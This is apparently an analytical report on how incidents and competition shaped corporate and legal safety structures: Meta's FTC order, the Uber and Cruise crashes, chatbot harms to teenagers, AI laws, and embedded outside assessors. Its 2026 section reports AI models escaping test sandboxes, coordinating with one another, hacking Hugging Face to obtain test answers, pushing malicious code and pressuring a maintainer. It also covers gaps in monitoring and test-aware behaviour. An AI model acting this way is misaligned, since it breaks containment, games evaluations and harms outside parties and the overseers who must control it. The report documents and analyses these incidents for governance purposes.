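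- An independent privacy committee of the board, whose members only a supermajority of directors can remove.
- Compliance officers whom only that committee can remove, so that Mark Zuckerberg can't fire them.
- Quarterly certificates of compliance from Zuckerberg and the compliance officers, who face personal civil and criminal penalties for a false one.
- An outside assessor who does independent testing instead of relying mainly on managers' assurances. The FTC can remove the assessor.
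- A privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, with a written record.

On paper, this structure is far stronger than any of the voluntary review offices or advisory boards, because the reviewers have legal backing, the assessor has access, and the chief executive can't dissolve it. But it covers only privacy, so a chatbot that gave a teenager dangerous advice without misusing anyone's data could pass the review.

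The scandal led to the order, but the 2012 settlement gave the FTC the power to demand so much. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because they thought it too weak, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2025). The order took effect in April 2020, two years after the scandal broke.

The new assessor's first report, on the six months to April 2021, identified gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme that together created substantial risks to the public. That suggests the assessor was more willing to criticise Meta than PwC had been. The FTC cited the findings in May 2023 when it proposed stricter terms. These would bar Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the programme had no material gaps. They would also bar it from using minors' data to target advertisements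 or feed its algorithms, as MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions* reported.

Those terms would have made the privacy review a real condition of release, because an outsider could have held up launches. Meta has so far kept them from taking effect, arguing that only the federal court that approved the 2020 settlement, not the FTC, could change it. A judge ruled in 2023 that the court had no jurisdiction, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2025 and sent the case back. The FTC then paused its own proceeding (Hughes, 2025, *FTC pauses administrative case against Meta as court decides agency's authority*).

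In April 2026 the government asked the judge to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the FTC, as MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026) reported. In the latest reported hearing, Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The 2020 order remains in force, but the FTC has not been able to impose the stricter terms it proposed more than three and a half years ago.

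### Automating the reviews

Meanwhile, Meta changed how it carries out the reviews. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) cites internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90 percent of its risk assessments. Previously, human assessors had to approve a product update before it reached users. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team itself then confirms that it has met those requirements. Human review continues for some projects, but in most cases the product team decides whether to ask for it.

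Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it audits the automated decisions. It also cited its privacy spending, which TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* put at over $8 billion. However, the documents showed Meta was also considering automation for sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people.

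There is a decent case for some automation. Meta changes its products constantly, and a person who checks hundreds of trivial updates may have little attention left for a dangerous one. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook policy official, told Allyn and Bond that companies wanting both speed and quality will need more AI, checked by humans.

The weak point is the questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, who directed Meta's Responsible Innovation team until 2022, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy. He added that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Microsoft's reviews have the same weakness, but Microsoft is not known to have automated as much of the judgment that follows.

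In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 people from its risk staff. Most reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* quotes Meta as explaining that, with better technology, "we don't need as many roles".

None of this necessarily breaks the order. The FTC describes the order as requiring Meta to review each product and document its decisions, but does not mention a human reviewer. Reviews of misinformation or harm to minors mostly fall outside the order, so Meta can cut them back with less legal risk. Still, Meta could not abolish the privacy reviews as it had abolished Krieger's team, though the order did not protect the reviews' staff or the way they worked.

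Meta's voluntary response to the same scandal did much worse in court. After the news broke, Facebook promised a comprehensive investigation of other apps that might have misused data. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge found that investigation "willfully ineffective", partly because senior leaders had pressed staff to keep costs down (Smalley, 2026, *Meta on the spot for $25 billion under New Mexico privacy ruling*). The judge also found that Facebook knew when it made the promise that it couldn't investigate that thoroughly. This comes close to a judicial finding of decoupling, though Meta plans to appeal the ruling and its $25 billion penalty.

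### Uber's fatal test crash

Road regulators can take a dangerous car off the street, so they have more immediate power than a privacy agency. Two self-driving companies lost permission to operate after serious incidents, and both then built new safety structures.

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't punish anyone, reported its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking while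 Uber's software was driving.

The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named this as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit had no safety division or dedicated safety manager. A few months earlier it had gone from two employees in each car to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for weak oversight of testing.

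Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing, and the company stopped its tests elsewhere for nine months. When it resumed testing in Pittsburgh, it put two employees in each car and limited the cars' speed. It also set up an outside safety advisory board and introduced a safety management system, a formal method long used by airlines to find and reduce risks. In 2019 it published a framework for a safety case, years before AI developers began seriously discussing safety cases.

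The crash almost certainly caused much of this, since the unit had lacked even a safety manager. But The Information reported in December 2018 that Robbie Miller, a manager at Uber, had emailed executives days before the crash to warn about frequent accidents and poorly supervised drivers. He recommended going back to two people per car. As with Microsoft's Bing, a clear internal warning had not been enough to prompt changes.

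Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, another self-driving company, in December 2020. Aurora did not have to keep Uber's safety structures, but much of the expertise moved with the business. Nat Beuse, who had led safety at the Uber unit, took the same job at Aurora. In 2021 Aurora published its own safety case framework and created its own advisory board. These look like successors to Uber's safety structures, but Aurora already took safety seriously and might have done the same without buying the unit.

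### Cruise's misleading reports

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise got into more trouble for what it told regulators than for the crash. When staff met officials the next day, they tried to play the full video but had connection problems, and they did not mention that the car had dragged a pedestrian. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. California suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, 2023. In its January 2024 report, the law firm found no deliberate attempt to deceive officials.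 It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other senior people and about a quarter of its staff. It recalled its 950 cars to change the software and appointed a new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner. Two federal agencies then turned some of its promises into duties:

- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, over incomplete crash reports. It also accepted at least two years of extra reporting and oversight.
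- In November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report. It agreed to pay $500,000 and to run a safety compliance programme for three years in return for avoiding prosecution.

Less than four weeks later, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the cost of expanding. In February 2025 it cut about half of Cruise's remaining staff, and Kenner also left. General Motors moved many of the other employees to its own driver-assistance work.

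After the closure, the duties imposed on Cruise applied to almost nothing, though they had not failed. Nobody can say whether Cruise's reformed safety organisation would have stopped a profitable launch. The incident probably contributed to the closure, since Cruise lost a year while its competitor Waymo expanded. In that sense, it was more effective at removing a risky operator than at making it safer.

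The duty that lasted, crash reporting, applied to the whole industry. After Herzberg's death, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers to submit safety assessments before testing on public roads. NHTSA did not do this, but in June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and it later fined Cruise for incomplete reports. The order came three years after the Tempe crash and also covered driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's, so Herzberg's death was at most one of its causes. NHTSA loosened some of the reporting rules in 2025, but the duty outlasted both Uber's self-driving unit and Cruise.

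### Young users of chatbots

The clearest recent link between incidents and safeguards is in products that teenagers use. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had killed himself after months of intense conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Other families also sued, including the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who filed against OpenAI in August 2025. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that November.

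In August 2025 Reuters published extracts from more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules on what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to engage children in conversations that were "romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reviewed and approved the rules with those passages included.

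| Company | What it changed for young users |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Links to a crisis line (October 2024), a separate model for teenagers (December 2024), activity reports for parents (March 2025), no open-ended chats for under-18s (November 2025) |
| OpenAI | Parental controls (September 2025), software that estimates whether a user is under 18 (from January 2026) |
| Meta | No romantic conversations with teenagers or discussion of self-harm with them (August 2025), teenagers' access to AI characters suspended (announced January 2026) |

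The timing strongly suggests that the incidents mattered. Character.AI announced its first measures on the day Garcia sued. When it ended open-ended chats for minors, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. But California had also passed a chatbot law two weeks earlier, and two US senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors the day before the announcement. The same deaths had helped prompt those proposals, so the incidents had their effect partly through the regulation that was expected to follow.

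Character.AI's ban also hurt its business, because long conversations were its main product. The company said that less than 10 percent of its users reported being under 18, so the loss was limited if users had reported their ages truthfully. OpenAI's parental controls are milder. Parents can set quiet hours, turn off some features and receive an alert if their child seems to be in serious distress. But the teenager must agree to link the accounts and can unlink them later, though the parent is notified.

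The companies chose to make all the changes in the table. A family's lawsuit rarely creates a public rule unless it reaches a judgment. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case proceed and refused at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech, so other companies could expect similar suits to survive. But in January 2026 Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders. Such settlements compensate the families without a court deciding what a safe chatbot must do.

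State attorneys general can ask for more, because they can seek court orders that change a product for everyone. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more states followed on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026). The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. OpenAI's well-being council can only advise, so it is unlikely to satisfy the states.

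The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) describes an August 2026 settlement in which Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to change Instagram and Facebook for users under 18. Teenagers get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 am, and only a parent can lift either. An independent auditor will report regularly and can take concerns directly to the states.

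In Smalley's *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections* (2026), James Speta, a law professor at Northwestern University, said the changes in Meta's settlement are "designed to reduce engagement". Meta makes money from the time people spend on its apps, so the settlement works against its commercial interest. A federal judge has approved it, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. It is too recent to judge by its effects, and its published terms do not mention chatbots.

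### When the company fails

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Futurism, October 2026). Intimate conversations, some of them with children, had become assets that the company could sell to pay its creditors, a problem that none of the usual safeguards is meant to handle.

American bankruptcy law offers some protection. Governments can go on enforcing safety and consumer laws against a bankrupt company, although private lawsuits are normally paused and the people who brought them join the other creditors waiting for money. A judge must approve a sale, and can appoint an ombudsman to advise on personal data if the sale would conflict with the company's privacy policy. But a buyer can often take the business free of many old claims, and doesn't automatically inherit the old management's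 promises.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of users' chats, according to *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (TechSpot, November 2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (December 2026) said that the service would keep running and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

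If that condition holds, the most sensitive data will stay out of the sale, probably in part because the states intervened. The condition doesn't determine how the new owner will treat teenagers who sign up afterwards. Character.AI adopted its ban on open-ended chats on its own, and a new owner that paid a small fraction of the old valuation may want to win back users. The buyer could relax the ban unless the court or a settlement makes it binding, but state law would still apply, because it covers whoever runs the chatbot.

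Age checks and crisis messages need maintenance, but the staff who know how they work can also leave during a bankruptcy. A new owner could then inherit software that none of its employees understand. Aurora hired Uber's head of safety, but nothing requires any buyer of Character.AI to keep the equivalent staff.

### Voluntary practices that became law

Some duties now apply before a company has done anything wrong. Several of them began as things AI companies did voluntarily.

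| Law | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar duties, with 72 hours to report an incident | Signed in December 2025; takes effect in January 2027 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots must have a protocol for users who mention suicide, and extra protections for minors | In force since January 2026; annual reports begin in July 2027 |
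| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers must assess serious risks and report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

California's SB 53 copies existing practice most closely. Anthropic published the first major safety framework in 2023, and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to write their own. Under the law, a developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must usually report a critical incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

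Each company still writes its own framework, so it can choose vague or modest commitments. In an early dispute over wording, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act independently for long periods. If OpenAI did violate its framework, it broke the law, whereas before 2026 it would only have broken a promise.

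The main causes of SB 53 were expert concern and AI companies' existing practices, and no single incident seems to have caused it. Its author, state senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stronger bill in February 2024, mainly because of disasters that advanced AI might cause. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended transparency and incident reporting, and Wiener wrote SB 53 along those lines. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which would have been less likely if the bill had demanded something quite new.

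**SB 243**, by contrast, would be hard to explain without the deaths linked to chatbots. State senator Steve Padilla introduced it in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued Character.AI. Padilla cited her son's death, and Garcia testified for the bill. An operator must publish its protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. It must also remind users it knows to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

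Public alarm over the deaths put companion chatbots on the political agenda, but ordinary bargaining decided how strict the law would be. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, withdrew its support after late amendments weakened the bill. On the day Newsom signed it, he vetoed a tougher bill that would have barred companies from offering minors companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them.

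AI scandals had less influence on the reporting rules in the **EU AI Act**. The European Commission proposed incident reporting for high-risk systems in April 2021, well before ChatGPT's release. It modelled much of the Act on product safety law, which already required medical device manufacturers to report serious incidents. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, during negotiations, in response to the new chatbots' abilities and popularity.

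A voluntary code explains how developers of these models can comply, and sets deadlines of two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. Meta refused, but must still obey the Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They would move from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Companies and governments had complained that the technical standards were not ready.

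In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety. SB 243, which followed the deaths of children, therefore has some political protection that SB 53 lacks, although SB 53 covers larger potential disasters.

A reporting law's usefulness also depends on how it defines an incident. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control over a model, catastrophic harm, some thefts of a model, and models that deceive their developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. It might not cover a model that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody.

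## Monitoring and outside inspection after the 2026 break-ins

Models from four companies did this in 2026, all of them during security tests. OpenAI's case is the best documented.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and turned off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. Some of the models got stuck and looked for the answers elsewhere. They reached the internet, left messages for one another, and on July 11 broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might store solutions to the test.

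OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. The design of the test also contributed. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks mentioned in the models' messages. Some copies of the model recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in.

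OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May one of its teams saw a model leaving messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on July 5 did not understand what had been happening. They fixed the immediate fault, and testing resumed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced the attack on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on July 19, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its models' role on July 21.

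OpenAI already had software that could probably have caught the break-in. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and flag signs of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It says the current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That comparison favours OpenAI, because it had since improved the monitors by studying this incident.

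### What OpenAI changed

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| July 21 | Disclosed the incident and tightened controls on its research systems |
| July 28–29 | Said it had deactivated the research model, and named its outside investigators |
| August 26 | Published a technical report and announced wider monitoring |
| September 28 | Published guidelines for safety cases |
| October 23 | Described new offline environments for training and testing |
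| November 9 | Introduced Control Room, a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads |
| November 16 | Announced four groups of outside assessors |
| November 18 | Set out its safeguards from training to public release |

The most expensive step was a pause in training. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release and moved staff to security and safety work. That pause lasted two weeks, but the company's largest planned run was still on hold on August 26, more than five weeks after it discovered the break-in. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI later said it had also paused evaluations of its most capable models, and that stopping had hurt its competitive position. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI had published by October 23, describes how the company would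 resume training. OpenAI had used its strongest models to look for ways out of the new training environments.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. If the on-call staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI also said it was clarifying its incident plan, including when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This addresses the failure in May, when the people who saw the problem and those in charge of security understood it differently.

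By November OpenAI was training models offline, and a run would stop automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet. The company could also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports on a three-week exercise inside the company that found gaps in its monitoring as it stood on July 21. OpenAI says in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

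The guidelines for safety cases are less developed. They cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misbehaviour by models. In September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. The guidelines will work more like a statement of principles than a binding requirement until OpenAI finishes the framework and someone has the power to stop a run that lacks a good enough safety case.

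### The outside investigation

OpenAI's first account left out many details. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding more detail, and OpenAI said the same day that it would publish a technical report. On July 25 Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he had asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. He had also asked for $100 million of computing power to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Public pressure therefore probably affected how much OpenAI published, or at least when it committed to publishing.

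OpenAI's technical report ran to 37 pages. On the same day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published their own 91-page report. Three investigators had spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They wrote in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that, apart from the redactions they noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

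The investigation was narrow. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for an analysis of July 7 to 13 only, while Redwood Research gives the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. Neither range includes the missed warnings in May or the days after July 13, when the models took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for information about both.

METR has since called for deeper investigations into why models misbehave. The Decoder reported that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour, all of which would have taken three people more than six days.

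### Assessors inside the company

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The alternative is to place outsiders in the company while it trains its models.

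Anthropic was the first to pledge this. On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published its principles for such evaluations, which give the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The agreements followed in November.

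| Assessor | What it will examine | Known arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, has only preliminary agreement |
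| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; a public report |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public terms for outside inspection. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets access to several models and their raw chains of thought. OpenAI uses at least one of these models only internally. Transluce can also read selected tests, many records of past training and OpenAI's safety-case documents. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and it approves the people Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no fee, though OpenAI pays for the computing.

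Transluce controls what its report says, but it can't publish results about internal-only models, the category that caused most of the trouble in July. OpenAI sees the report in advance and can ask Transluce to remove confidential information. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete version.

Apollo has similar terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may not ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. These terms still give Apollo more freedom than evaluators had before the break-in. When METR (2026) published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications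 and legal staff had to approve the post.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first goes to its contact there, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee. It can also approach the committee directly, which lets assessors bypass the managers whose work they are examining. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so nobody independent of OpenAI makes the final decision.

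Transluce's published terms do not specify who can end the pilot early. That matters less than it would in a permanent arrangement, because OpenAI can end the whole programme by letting short agreements expire. The two sides plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

All this falls well short of Altman's promise, and Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a training run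 might well keep quiet. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has since complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo may therefore be unable to answer its main questions. The complaint at least shows that assessors can publicly criticise the terms while the pilot is running.

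Goodfire's independence is the most doubtful. Mowshowitz thought its role looked like contract work for OpenAI, and relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down.

### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic blamed both the configuration error and the models' behaviour, which it judged misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued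 their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported a separate case that occurred during its own test in July. With internet access on and cyber safeguards off, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not change how often it attacked. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also remarked more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they think a situation is real.

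CNN reported in August that Meta had confirmed a similar incident, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google had both given METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. That work came before the incidents and can't explain them. Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic is more useful.

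| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Its own account | A 37-page technical report on Hugging Face | Assessments of its four incidents and of the British case |
| Outsiders' account of an incident | METR and Redwood, within dates that OpenAI set | The UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test itself |
| Outside test of its monitoring | Three weeks from July 21 | Three weeks in March, before the incidents |
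| Assessors inside the company | Agreements with four groups, with limited access | Pledged employee-level access before OpenAI did |

OpenAI published more about how a single incident developed, including the warnings it missed. But the outsiders in the British case had run the test themselves and could repeat it, so they relied less on the developer for evidence.

The outside test of Anthropic's monitoring in March found several weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has patched. According to METR (2026), none of them severely undermined the main claims in the company's risk report. METR was more critical of a later report, which it reviewed in October 2026. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the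 company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public would not have learned this from Anthropic's report, which is a good argument for letting outsiders see confidential material.

Anthropic has since delayed its next model to improve security and alignment, though its chief executive said no incident had prompted this.

### How much the break-in changed

OpenAI's response went further than most earlier ones. Those mostly changed a product, but OpenAI changed the conditions under which it trains models, and its new rules cover models that no customer will use. A release gate would not have examined the research model behind most of the July break-in, because that model was not being released. OpenAI also lost time in a close race by pausing, and it let in outsiders who have criticised it publicly.

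The break-in was only one reason for the changes. OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards because of the break-in "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model". It would have needed stronger protections for a model that reached the Critical threshold even if nothing had happened at Hugging Face. Outside inspection was already growing. The three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring began on July 21, the day the company disclosed its role, so the two sides had almost certainly arranged it beforehand. The break-in probably led OpenAI to extend monitoring and inspection sooner and further than it had planned. The pause seems the least likely of these measures to have happened without the break-in.

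There are also reasons to doubt that the changes will last. They are largely voluntary, and OpenAI made them in the same months that it reorganised its Preparedness work and dismissed two of the people who had helped investigate the break-in. The pause also kept OpenAI out of the market only briefly, since GPT-6 Astra went on sale about six weeks after the disclosure.

Legislation could make some of the changes harder to reverse. OpenAI's October policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, cited the Hugging Face incident and urged governments to enact safety and security requirements. Even without new legislation, California could enforce OpenAI's monitoring and 30-minute rules under SB 53 if the company put them in its published safety framework.

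### The four tests, less than five months on

| Structure | Still exists? | Authority | Staff and money | Used against commercial interest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of training and tests | Yes, and wider than in July | Staff should pause a run after an unresolved severe alert | OpenAI says it is spending significantly more computing power on it, but gives no amount | Too early to judge |
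| Safety cases for training | As guidelines, with a framework in progress | None yet that binds the company | Unknown | Too early to judge |
| Outside assessors | Yes, on short agreements | Can report and complain, but can't stop a run | OpenAI pays for computing; Transluce takes no fee | Too early to judge |

All three still exist, but that means little after such a short time. OpenAI's leaders paused training against the company's commercial interest, but they did so in an emergency, and the pause doesn't show that an engineer with a worrying alert could stop an expensive run on an ordinary day. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of a working standing check, though that decision was about release rather than training.

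The assessors will probably provide the first real evidence. Transluce's pilot should end in January, and Transluce has promised to list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that such assessments "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. If an assessor publishes a damaging report in 2027 and OpenAI then renews that assessor's agreement with broader access, that would be a much better sign than anything the company has announced so far.

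## How competition weakens or spares safety structures

OpenAI's outside assessors are starting work while the company competes with Anthropic and Google for customers and prepares to sell shares. Such competition can lead managers to weaken a safety structure by giving testers less time, stopping reviewers from blocking launches, cutting staff, or rewriting the threshold a model must meet. Companies usually publish a new threshold, but outsiders tend to learn of the other changes only from leaks and former employees.

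### Google's answer to ChatGPT

Google already had chatbot technology when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but had mostly kept it from the public. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean told employees that December that Google faced more "reputational risk" than a small start-up and was moving more conservatively. Earlier scandals probably contributed to this caution.

Google's caution didn't last. The New York Times reported that its management had declared a "code red" and moved teams onto AI products. In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to introduce a fast-track review called the "Green Lane" and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept.

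Google's ethics and safety staff told Bloomberg that April that they had instructions not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. According to Bloomberg, Jen Gennai, who led the reviewers, had said in December that products still needed a perfect score on child safety, but that 80 or 85 percent, instead of 99, might be enough on fairness. Employees who tried Bard before its launch called it "a pathological liar", and one said its advice on landing a plane would lead to a crash. As Google rushed to launch Bard, Gennai removed a recommendation by two reviewers against launching it. Google released Bard on March 21 and said responsible AI remained a top priority.

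This is the best-documented case of competition weakening a safety structure, because Google changed its review process within weeks of a competitor's success and discussed speed as a reason. Even an embarrassing error may have added to the hurry. When Bard made a factual mistake in its promotional video in February, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Investors were probably more worried about Google falling behind Microsoft than about one wrong answer.

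### Less time and fewer people

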